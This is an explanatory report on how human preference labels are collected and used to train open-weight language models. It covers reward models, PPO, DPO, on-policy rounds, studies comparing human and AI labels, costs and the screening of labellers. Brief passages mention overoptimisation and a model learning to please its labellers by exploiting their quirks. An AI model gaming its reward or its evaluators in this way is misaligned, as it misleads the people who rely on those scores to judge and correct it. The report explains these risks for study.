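# Human-labelled feedback for open language models: whether it improves them, and how labelling shapes what they learn

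## How human judgements are turned into training

An open-weight model is a language model whose parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, anyone can download and train further. Meta's Llama models are a well-known example. Developers who build on these models often pay people to compare, score or correct the models' answers, then adjust the parameters so that the models give more answers of the kind those people favoured. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although some versions don't use reinforcement learning. Even a fairly small contract with a company that recruits and manages the judges costs about $500,000, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF. Whether this produces a better model than no further training, or than cheaper judgements from another language model, depends first on how training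 uses the human judgements.

### From a base model to a preference pair

The process starts with a base model, which a developer has trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, since both patterns occur in text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the model more likely to answer. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of those answers.

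This stage uses modest amounts of data. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT, the model that set the pattern for much later work (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Meta's team stopped at 27,540 examples for Llama 2 (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). They had noticed that the fine-tuned model's answers were often competitive with those people had written, and concluded that the effort of writing more would be more useful elsewhere.

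People can usually tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves. So in the next stage, the fine-tuned model produces two answers to one prompt, and a paid labeller picks the better one. Llama 2's labellers wrote the prompts themselves and saw answers from two variants of the model at different settings of randomness. They also rated how much better their choice was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". Each comparison produces a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Labellers can also give scores or rewrite answers, but pairs are more common. The chosen answer is only better than the rejected one. Both may be wrong, as Lambert points out, and a model can still learn from the pair.

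### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

Labellers cannot judge every answer a model writes during training. The classic solution is to train a second model, the reward model, to stand in for them. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The link between those numbers and the labellers' choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

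P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ squeezes any gap between them into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then minimises a loss, a penalty for each pair that is small when the formula gave the labeller's actual choice a high probability:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the formula predicts that a labeller will pick A 73% of the time. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the labeller picks A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the labeller picks B. A label for B pulls the scores together about 2.7 times as hard as a label for A pushes them apart. At a gap of 3, the prediction is 95%, and the two losses are 0.05 and 3.05. A careless mistake on an easy pair therefore does more harm than one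 on a close pair.

The formula's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so a score means nothing on its own. The formula also has to fit everything a labeller cares about onto one scale. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the things a single number compresses. He also notes that people's preferences shift with context and sometimes form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no set of scores can reproduce.

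With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy, which is simply the name for the model that writes the answers. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise, averaged over the policy's answers, is

r(answer) − β log( π(answer) / π₀(answer) )

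where π is the probability that the policy gives an answer and π₀ is the probability that the fine-tuned starting model gave it. The second term is a charge for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets the price. It is there because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it learned from. Without the charge, training can find odd answers that score well and read badly, a failure known as overoptimisation. No person is in this loop. For InstructGPT it ran on 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels at all, so whatever the labellers wanted reached the policy only through the reward model.

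Rejection sampling is a simpler way to use the same scores. The current model writes several answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the top-scoring answer to each prompt, as if a person had written it.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the reward model is dispensable. Their starting point is that the objective above has a known best solution: the ideal policy gives each answer its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Turned round, this says that an answer's reward equals β log(π/π₀) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant is hopeless to compute. But Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels, and what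 remains is a loss that training can apply to the policy itself. For a chosen answer C and a rejected answer R:

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(C) / π₀(C) ) − log( π(R) / π₀(R) ) ] )

This is the reward-model loss again, except that an answer's "score" is now how much more likely the policy is to write it than the starting model was. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. It makes the largest updates on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round and smaller ones on pairs it already ranks correctly.

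With β at 0.1, a gap of 1 requires the probability of the chosen answer to rise by a factor of about 22,000 relative to that of the rejected one. If this change is spread evenly over two answers of 200 tokens each, the probability of each token shifts by only about 2.5%.

DPO is simpler than PPO, and open developers use it widely. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), the Allen Institute for AI's fully documented recipe for retraining Llama 3.1, uses SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. In its basic form, though, DPO learns from a fixed set of answers. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that, under their assumptions, DPO cannot make a good answer more likely if that answer is missing from the data. The theorem is an idealisation, because a real network shares parameters between answers,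 so training on one can affect others. Even so, their experiments pointed the same way. Improving the chosen answers consistently improved the trained model, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference.

### Rounds and on-policy data

One pass through this process (sample answers from the current model, have labellers judge them, retrain) is a round. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the comparison and optimisation steps could be repeated indefinitely, but most of their own comparisons came from models that had been through SFT only. For Llama 2, Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, and Touvron and colleagues trained five successive versions of the model on them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent Meta project that went through 15 generations of a model for chat characters and rebuilt its rejection-sampling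 data from fresh conversations at each one.

Buying all the labels at once would be easier. The argument for rounds is that labels teach most when they concern on-policy data, meaning answers from the model in training or a close relative of it. (Reinforcement learning theory uses the term more strictly, for data from the policy exactly as it stands at each update. People cannot label that fast.)

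As the policy improves, its answers change, and a reward model trained on its earlier answers starts to misjudge the new ones. Touvron and colleagues therefore gathered new comparisons before each new version. Fresh answers also make the labels more useful to the policy, which learns little from labels on mistakes it never makes. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, add that fresh sampling matters most when the starting policy rarely gives the best answers, because training can then move towards them gradually. Where the policy already tends to give good answers, ordinary supervised training on a fixed dataset can be enough.

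In the cleanest test, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) held the loss function constant and varied only whether the answers came from a fixed dataset or from the model being trained. On all four datasets, the models trained on their own current answers reached a higher peak win rate (the share of comparisons in which a model's answer beats a rival's), and they generally did better for the same amount of drift from the starting model. The models trained on fixed data were better at telling which of two answers had won, but they wrote worse answers.

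Training on a model's own answers does not always work better than training on answers from other models. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, ran DPO on three open models and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with reference answers. One pass of training on its own answers raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate from 24.6% to 34.0%, compared with 27.7% for training on other models' answers. Zephyr, which started at 8.1%, reached only 13.7% with its own answers but 20.8% with the others'. After that first pass on other models' answers, Zephyr gained far more from a second pass on its own, reaching 33.3% against 23.8%. Phi-2, the smallest of the three, got slightly worse when trained on its own answers. Sun and colleagues infer that a model needs variety early on and benefits from its own answers later, which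 seems a fair reading of these results, though three models are too few to establish a general rule.

In both the DeepMind experiments and Sun's, a model judged the fresh answers. The results support sampling from the current policy, but they don't show how much is gained by having people label those samples. The evidence for using human labels there is mostly company practice, and Lambert, who recommends on-policy collection, concedes that the need for it "is not well documented".

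### What "improvement" can mean

A developer who reports that human labels improved a model may mean that the reward model predicts labels better, that the policy scores higher on tests, or that people prefer the policy when they use it. One of these can improve without the others, and this happens often enough that it helps to check which one a given number measures.

Reward-model accuracy is the easiest to check, since it needs only some pairs held back from training. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of unfamiliar labellers 69.6% of the time. This is close to a ceiling, since the labellers agreed with one another on only about 73% of pairs. Touvron and colleagues held that, other things being equal, higher reward-model accuracy translates directly into a better chat model. Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment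 Ceiling* (2023), objected that nobody had proved the link between a policy's reward-model score and its results in later evaluation. Later results favour their objection. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, in *RewardBench 2* (2025), used PPO to train one policy against 17 different reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some of the highest scorers failed to help because they were built on a different line of models from the policy. The same benchmark did predict how well a reward model picks the best of 16 ready-made answers (a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models), so accuracy is worth having, but it is a poor guide to how good a policy training will produce.

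Test scores and human preference can also move in opposite directions. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, yet RLHF training lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, until Ouyang and colleagues mixed some of the original pretraining text back in. Training can also raise one test score while lowering another. In the largest Tülu 3 model, the DPO stage raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 30.4% to 49.8% but lowered the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 63.4 to 59.9.

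Preference in use is the hardest to measure, because it takes real users. Nie and colleagues tested eight successive models on randomly chosen groups of users on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger for seven days each. Seven beat the baseline, by up to 8.8% on how widely people engaged and 19.4% on how deeply. This is strong evidence that the whole process increased engagement. It is weaker evidence about the effect of human labels, since each new model also reflected data from users' behaviour, and people may keep talking to a chat character whose answers they would not judge to be better.

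### The gap in the public record

Outsiders can check little of this. Lambert's chapter says that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The accompanying lecture says "very few", but both name NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best case. Meta released the Llama 2 models and summary statistics for its 1.4 million comparisons, but not the comparisons themselves. Tülu 3 was released with its data, which came from public datasets and synthetic text.

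The shortage also sustains itself, because teams without their own human data turn to AI labels (judgements by a language model in place of a person) or to reward models that someone else has trained. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recent open recipe, uses the prompts from a well-known human preference dataset but ignores the human labels, and takes every score from a ready-made reward model. Recipes like this are easy to reproduce, but they add nothing to what is known about buying new human labels. Most of that knowledge comes from companies' descriptions of data that nobody else can examine, and a smaller part comes from the few public datasets on which researchers can run controlled comparisons.

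## Deciding whether to pay for human labels or use AI labels

One experiment would go a long way towards settling whether human labels are worth buying. It would start from a single model, after SFT but before any preference training, and a single set of prompts with two answers to each. From these a developer would make four versions of the model:

- one with no preference training
- one trained on AI labels for those pairs
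- one trained on human labels for the same pairs
- one trained on a mixture, such as human labels for a tenth of the pairs and AI labels for the rest

The training algorithm and the number of steps would stay the same. People who had not supplied any of the training labels would then compare the four models' answers without knowing which model produced each answer.

If the models trained on human and AI labels learned from different answers, a difference in their scores could come from either the answers or the labels. If the AI labeller had itself learned from human labels, the model trained on its labels would reflect both human and AI judgements. Each model also needs several training runs, because scores vary by chance. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in their own experiments in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, and they disregard gaps smaller than 0.8 percentage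 points on their benchmarks for trained policies, or 2 points on their benchmark for reward models. Several of the results below differ by less than that.

None of the studies below runs all four versions with people as the final judges. The first well-known system to use AI labels, in 2022, used them for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025). By 2023, a Google team had reported that labels from a strong model worked nearly as well as human ones.

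### A very small model against crowd workers

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, came closest to the ideal experiment. They used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 public dataset, in which crowd workers chose the more helpful or less harmful of two chatbot answers. They removed long examples and split the remaining pairs, about 100,000, in half. They trained OPT-125M, a small language model with 125 million parameters, on the human labels in one half and used it to label the other. Then they trained larger models with SFT and DPO on that second half, once with the small model's labels and once with the original human labels. They also tried labels from GPT-4, which they simply prompted to choose between the answers.

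Their main measure was "gold reward", the average score that a large, separate reward model gave to the trained model's answers. For OPT-1.3B, a model about ten times the size of the small labeller, the results were as follows. (The score for the untrained model comes from subtracting the gains that Tao and Li report.)

| Labels used to train OPT-1.3B | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| None (no fine-tuning of any kind) | about 2.2 |
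| GPT-4 | 4.52 |
| Crowd workers | 4.63 |
| OPT-125M | 4.84 |
| OPT-125M, only the 61% of pairs where it agreed with the crowd workers | 4.78 |
| OPT-125M, only the pairs where it disagreed with them | 4.01 |

Training on any of these labels beat no training by a wide margin, and the source of the labels made little difference. Even labels that contradicted the crowd workers on every pair produced about 70% of the full gain, so much of the improvement can't depend on who chose the answers. Some of it presumably comes from the SFT stage, which teaches a raw model to answer like an assistant whichever answer in a pair it copies. A baseline with SFT but no preference training would have separated the effects of the two stages.

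Labels from the small model, OPT-125M, also beat human labels for training larger OPT models and three other model families. Mistral-7B, for instance, scored 7.90 with the small model's labels and 7.19 with human labels. But OPT-125M had learned to label from about 50,000 human labels, so the experiment shows that a developer can use human labels to get more pairs labelled, not that a developer can do without them. Far fewer human labels seem to be enough to come close to the same result as human labelling. When Tao and Li trained the small model on only a sixteenth of the data, or roughly 6,000 human labels, its labels produced a score of 4.31, against 4.37 for human labels. Labels from GPT-4, which had no training on this dataset's labels, did slightly worse than the crowd workers' labels.

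Tao and Li also asked GPT-4 to compare the finished models on 100 prompts, and the win rate was close to 50% in every case. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten points, so the result rules out a large difference but not a modest one.

The 125-million-parameter model probably did well because its labels were more consistent than the crowd workers', not because it judged answers better. A small model trained on thousands of noisy labels can learn only the regular patterns in them, so the labels it produces have fewer random errors. On the pairs where it disagreed with the crowd workers, the gold reward model scored the small model's choice higher only 44% of the time, and scored the workers' choice 0.36 higher on average. These disagreements were also mostly over near-ties. When Tao and Li put the same pair to GPT-4 ten times, it gave its majority answer 84% of the time on pairs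 where the small model and the crowd workers agreed, but only 66% of the time on pairs where they disagreed.

### Weighting labels by confidence

If the small model goes wrong mainly on near-ties, then near-ties should count for less. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, built a training method on this idea. They turned a small model into an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model by training it on a portion of the human labels, usually 30%. It then scored both answers in each of the remaining pairs, and the gap between the two scores determined how much the pair counted:

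weight = 2 × (σ(gap) − 0.5)

Training multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight, which is 0 for a gap of 0, 0.46 for a gap of 1 and 0.91 for a gap of 3. Pairs the labeller is unsure about therefore have almost no effect on training.

Afzali and colleagues measured how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's answer above one from the same model after SFT alone, so 50% would mean that preference training had brought no improvement. In their main result, the weighted method reached 70.3% with 20% of the human labels, while standard DPO reached 69.7% with all of them. The 0.6-point gap is between single training runs and is best read as a tie, but matching standard DPO with a fifth of the human labels would still be a large saving.

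The results are stronger with 30% of the labels, where the weighted method beat the full set of human labels in seven of eight comparisons. Its average score was 68.8% for OPT-1.3B, against 66.4% with all the human labels, and 70.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, one of Alibaba's open-weight models, against 65.1%. The exception was OPT-1.3B on the combined HH-RLHF data, where the full set of human labels scored higher, at 71.9% against 69.9%.

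However, these comparisons change the weighting as well as the labeller. The AI-labelled pairs were weighted, while the human-labelled pairs went through plain DPO, which counts every pair equally. In a separate experiment, the small models' labels led the human ones by only 1.0 point for OPT-1.3B and 0.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B without any weighting or filtering. When Afzali and colleagues kept only the 30% of pairs on which the labeller was most confident, the leads grew to 4.4 and 6.4 points. So most of the advantage comes from discounting doubtful pairs, and a developer could do that with human labels too, for example by using strength ratings like those from Llama 2's labellers as weights. The two versions may also have had slightly different starting points, because each one's SFT stage used the answers its own labeller had chosen.

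### How good were the human labels?

Neither study tested AI labels against a recent human dataset made with trained labellers and detailed instructions, so their results are weak evidence about how AI labels compare with careful human ones. HH-RLHF dates from 2022 and is known to be noisy. The second dataset, TL;DR, contains judgements of summaries of Reddit posts and dates from 2020. Afzali and colleagues also used a third dataset, UltraFeedback, which appears under "Human" in their results table. According to their appendix, GPT-4 scored the answers in it, so those comparisons are between one model's labels and another's.

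*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence on how much this matters. Liu, Zeng and colleagues used the same recipe to train a separate reward model on each of about 40 public preference datasets, then averaged each model's scores over seven benchmarks. The part of HH-RLHF that deals with harmful requests scored lowest, at 44.8. HelpSteer3, a newer human-labelled dataset from NVIDIA, scored 68.2. An AI-labelled mixture made for the open model OLMo 2 scored highest, at 69.4.

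The datasets differ in their prompts, answers and sizes, so this is not a controlled test of the labels. A model trained on a dataset about refusing harmful requests would do badly on general benchmarks even if every label were right. Still, the two human datasets are 23 points apart, while HelpSteer3 and the best AI-labelled mixture are about one point apart. The choice of human labels seems to matter far more than the choice between human and AI labels, and results from HH-RLHF are weak evidence of how well human labels would work for a developer who buys them carefully.

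### Preference pairs that need no labels

Another approach removes the labeller entirely. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can improve by learning from the difference between two answers, even when both are worse than what it can already write. If a 3-billion-parameter model usually answers better than a 1-billion-parameter one from the same family, a developer can mark the larger model's answer as chosen every time, without having anyone judge the answers.

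A toy experiment by Geng and colleagues shows how this can work. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, since SFT teaches imitation. They then used DPO to train the original model to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, and its average rose to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. Training it to prefer two over three lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers left it almost unchanged. DPO on the three-over-two pairs had taught the model to write more headings, and it wrote far more than any example it had seen.

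The same thing happened with a skill that developers care about, solving school-level mathematics word problems, which the GSM8K benchmark measures. The student was the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after SFT, which scored 76.0%. The chosen answers came from a Llama model that scored 75.7%, and the rejected answers from a smaller one that scored 44.4%. DPO on these pairs raised the student's score to 81.5%, while SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered it to 70.3%.

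Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the idea for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. There a model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the correct one, θ*. Let θ_c be the better teacher and θ_r the worse one, both scaled to length 1, and let a_c and a_r be the cosines of their angles with θ*. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels pushes it along θ_c − θ_r, and

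(θ_c − θ_r) · θ* = a_c − a_r

This is positive whenever θ_c is the more accurate teacher, even if both teachers are poor, so the push always has a component towards the correct direction. The teachers' mistakes add a sideways component, which does harm when it lines up with the student's mistakes. That rarely happens in a space with many dimensions, because two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. For example, if the student is 80% accurate, the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, and there are more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers will improve the student.

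Geng and colleagues ran a full-scale test by replacing the preference data in the Tülu 3 recipe. The original data used answers from strong models, scored by GPT-4o. The replacement paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and always treated the larger model's answer as the better one. The student's average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4 with these label-free pairs and to 63.0 with the original data. When GPT-4o relabelled the weak pairs, it preferred the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time, and training on its labels gave 62.9. Paying for AI labels therefore brought no improvement over the size rule in this setting.

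The benefit of delta learning grew with the gap in quality between the two answers until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. Pairs from two very strong Qwen models, with the 72-billion-parameter model's answer chosen over that of a 32- or 14-billion one, made the student worse. Chosen answers from a model much weaker than the student helped less than others did. This partly fits the finding of Pan and colleagues that the quality of the chosen answers matters most, since quality mattered here up to about the student's own level but very little beyond it.

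According to Melikidze and colleagues, the label-free method of pairing responses from a large and a small model helped to train the recent open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3. Their tests support it for DPO but not for reward models. With DPO, pairs from a large and a small Qwen 3 model raised a policy's average on four benchmarks by 13.7 points, against 4.6 for randomly chosen pairs with AI labels. As training data for a reward model, the label-free pairs added 10.0 points, while the random pairs added 27.8. The label-free pairs also did much worse with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. A likely reason is that every pair compares the same two models, so a reward model can learn to recognise their styles without learning much about quality.

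These results seriously weaken the case for buying labels, because the label-free version is so cheap. But the benchmarks mostly test mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and instruction-following, and no people judged the answers, so we can't tell from them whether users would find the resulting model's tone, judgement or advice any better. The student had also already been through SFT on data that included answers written by people.

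### The case for people: Skywork-Reward-V2

The best evidence for human labels comes from the project that compared the public datasets. Liu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Skywork AI, set out to train better reward models from preference pairs that were already public. They collected 40 million pairs, most with labels of doubtful quality, and had people help sort the good labels from the bad.

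They began with about 80,000 pairs. For each one, language models wrote a short brief that gave the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what the user would want from a good answer, and how to judge this particular pair. People then labelled some of the pairs with the brief in front of them. They could use search engines and language models, and for factual claims they had to search, but the final decision was theirs. These are the "gold" labels. Labels that language models produced are "silver". The project then went through eight iterations of the same steps:

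1. Train a reward model on the silver labels, and use the gold labels to pick the best version of it.
2. Find the gold pairs that this reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and retrieve similar pairs from the unchecked pool. A wrong prediction brings in eight new pairs. For a correct one the number is 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice. At p = 0.6 that is four pairs, and at p = 0.9 it is one.
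3. Ask several strong language models to label the new pairs, showing them up to eight similar gold pairs as examples, and take a vote. Add these labels to the silver set and new human labels to the gold set, then start again.

This produced up to a million pairs. A final stage processed the remaining tens of millions without people. It used the best reward model so far and a second one trained only on gold labels, and language models settled some of the disagreements. About 26 million pairs were left. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept and 92% of those the models had reversed.

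Liu and colleagues reran the first iteration with parts of the method removed to find out what the human work contributed. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 on the benchmarks. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised that average by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Filtering with human labels raised it by 2.3 points, and the full method, in which the human labels also guided the language models, raised it by 3.2.

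In a longer comparison over all eight iterations, the reward model's average score reached 79.0 with human guidance and 74.2 without it. When the training data also included pairs whose labels the process had reversed, the averages were 83.0 with guidance and 74.5 without.

In another of their experiments, human labels were little better than AI labels unless the labellers had good instructions and tools. Labellers who saw only the conversation and the two answers, which is how many projects collect preferences, added just 0.4 points. Those who also had the written briefs added 1.1 points, and those who followed the full procedure, including the use of search engines and language models, added 3.2.

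These results should be discounted somewhat because they come from testing reward models on benchmarks, and a higher benchmark score doesn't reliably lead to a better policy. When Liu and colleagues trained policies, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks after SFT, between 31.6 and 34.4 after reinforcement learning with their older reward models, and 40.9 with the best new one. This is evidence that the project as a whole led to better answers, but they trained no policy with a reward model from the AI-only pipeline, so we don't know how much of the gain was due to people. The labelling models are also old now. They included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the early stages, and Liu and colleagues say they couldn't afford to use the strongest reasoning models at scale. Today's models would probably narrow the gap, but we won't know by how much until somebody repeats the experiment.

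### What each label costs

The studies give enough figures for a rough comparison of prices.

| Route | Cost | Human labels needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with briefs and tools | $0.10–$0.70 per label | Every pair | Estimate by Liu and colleagues |
| AI labels guided by human examples | $0.05 per label | A gold set | Planning assumption by Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o scores, as in Tülu 3 | About $0.04 per prompt | None | $10,000 for 271,000 prompts, from Geng and colleagues |
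| Bulk filtering by reward models | $0.01 per label | A gold set | Planning assumption by Liu and colleagues |
| A small trained labeller | Computing time only, including about 40 minutes of training | 20–30% of the pairs | Afzali and colleagues |
| Pairs ranked by model size | Nothing for labels | None | Geng and colleagues |

On these figures, a human label costs roughly 3 to 19 times as much as GPT-4o's scores for one prompt. The human price is probably low, since each label took between ten seconds and five minutes and some of the paper's authors labelled pairs without pay. Fewer than 20 labellers produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. The total was around 80,000 to 120,000 labels, for between $8,000 and $82,000. Even the higher figure is about a sixth of the $500,000 Lambert gives for a small contract with a labelling company.

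For planning, Liu and colleagues assume $0.50 per human label. A budget of $50,000 would then pay for 50,000 human labels and 500,000 guided AI labels. Half of the money would go to the human labels, which would make up about a tenth of the data. Liu and colleagues' version of this example also includes several million bulk labels, which the budget would not cover.

Choosing pairs well can reduce labelling costs further. Melikidze and colleagues found that policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with a large predicted difference in quality did better than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain predictions, a common approach when labels are expensive, worked worse than random selection for DPO but slightly better for training a reward model. A language model produced all the labels in this study, so expecting a saving with human labels is an extrapolation,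 though there is no obvious reason why it would disappear.

### Which judgements to give to people

Liu and colleagues also measured how often different labellers reproduced the gold labels, with separate figures for objective questions and matters of taste:

| Labeller | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
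| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

The gold labels came from people who used language models, so the test favours methods that combine the two. The comparison between people alone and language models alone is still informative, with a difference of 6 points on objective pairs and 13 on subjective ones. Human labels are most valuable where the right answer depends on what people like.

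On mathematics and programming, Liu and colleagues found language models more efficient and more reliable than their human labellers, who were not experts in every topic. A developer needs no preference labels, human or AI, where a program can check the answer, as in the last stage of Tülu 3. For factual questions, a language model with a search engine is a good choice, with people checking a sample. The case for buying human labels is strongest for tone, advice and other questions of taste, but these also have the least evidence. About three quarters of the Skywork pairs were objective, and the labellers started with objective and uncontroversial pairs and discarded any pair they couldn't decide.

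Developers also need to buy some human labels to check whether the AI labels match what users want. The Skywork project used its gold labels as training examples, as a guide to where the reward model was failing, and as the standard for choosing between versions of it.

The developer can start by buying a small number of human labels. Tao and Li's labeller worked about as well as the crowd workers after training on roughly 6,000 human labels, and 5,000 to 10,000 labels would cost between $500 and $7,000 at the Skywork prices. That many labels is enough to run a rough form of the four-way comparison on the developer's own model and prompts, with label-free pairs added as a fifth version to serve as a baseline. Many vendors would not take such a small job, so the developer may have to recruit the first labellers directly.

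## Choosing labellers and vendors

A developer who recruits labellers directly has to find candidates, test them and decide whom to keep. A vendor takes over most of that work, but the developer still has to say what makes a good labeller. Three projects from 2022 and 2023 described in some detail how they chose labellers, and each looked for different qualities.

### Three ways to screen labellers

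For InstructGPT, OpenAI wanted people who judged answers as its own researchers did. Ouyang and colleagues found candidates through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a large labelling vendor. They gave the candidates four tasks:

- flag the sensitive passages in a set of prompts and answers that the researchers had also flagged
- rank several answers to the same prompt, for comparison with the researchers' own judgements
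- write answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7
- name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech

OpenAI added the last task because it couldn't legally hire people by demographic group. The researchers aimed for 75% agreement on the flags and the rankings and a score of 6 for the written answers, but they treated these as soft cutoffs and used their judgement to make the final choice. They chose about 40 labellers.

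Anthropic tested its labellers much less. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be good judges of its answers. They started with US workers who held the "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. About 20 of these workers had produced roughly 80% of the data, so the researchers reviewed their conversations and kept the people whose dialogues were the most sophisticated and varied.

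When collecting the labels for HH-RLHF, Anthropic banned a few workers for very poor work but filtered nobody for disagreeing with its researchers. When the researchers checked afterwards, they and the workers had made the same choice only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Workers also often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. The light screening is probably one reason the dataset is so noisy.

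Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University set the strictest test for labellers in *Safe RLHF*. They needed labels to retrain an open 7-billion-parameter model, and they required candidates to match the researchers' answer key at least 90% of the time. They kept 70 of about 200 candidates. The team had considered Mechanical Turk and Upwork but recruited through a local labelling firm because they wanted legal agreements and face-to-face meetings. The labellers worked eight-hour weekdays for about $7 to $9 an hour, 2 to 2.6 times the local average.

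A 90% pass mark needs a long test. On 50 questions, a candidate who would match the answer key 85% of the time in the long run has a 22% chance of passing, and one whose true rate is exactly 90% has a 38% chance of failing. On 200 questions, the weaker candidate's chance of passing drops to about 3%.

The Safe RLHF labellers had passed a hard test, but on the real work they agreed with one another only 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety. Two people who each match an answer key on 90% of two-way choices, and who make their mistakes independently, would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so the real pairs were probably harder than the test questions. Yet the researchers, who inspected a tenth of every batch, approved at least 90% of the labels they saw. Approval is an easier standard than independent agreement, because an inspector may accept a label as reasonable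 even when they would have chosen the other answer themselves.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labellers from the same vendors without screening them, to find out whether the model also pleased people who hadn't helped to train it. These labellers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened labellers. This isn't a clean test, because the groups did different work and the screening was partly for sensitivity to harmful content. But the result doesn't support the idea that screening people for agreement with researchers makes their labels more consistent.

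The second group also addressed part of an older worry. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) used Scale AI's labellers both to train a model and to evaluate it, which they called "perilous". A good score shows that the model has learned to please those labellers, possibly by exploiting quirks in how they work. A developer should therefore keep some labellers back for the final test, ideally from a different vendor. OpenAI did not use a different vendor for its second group.

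People preferred the trained models to the starting ones in all three projects. But none of the projects compared models trained on accepted candidates' labels with models trained on rejected candidates' labels, so we don't know how much the screening contributed.

### Matching the test to the purpose of the labels

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that how a developer should choose labellers depends on why it wants their judgements. Labellers may be extending the developer's own judgement to cases it has no time to consider. They may be supplying evidence about something the developer doesn't know. Or they may have some authority to decide how the model behaves, because they represent the public.

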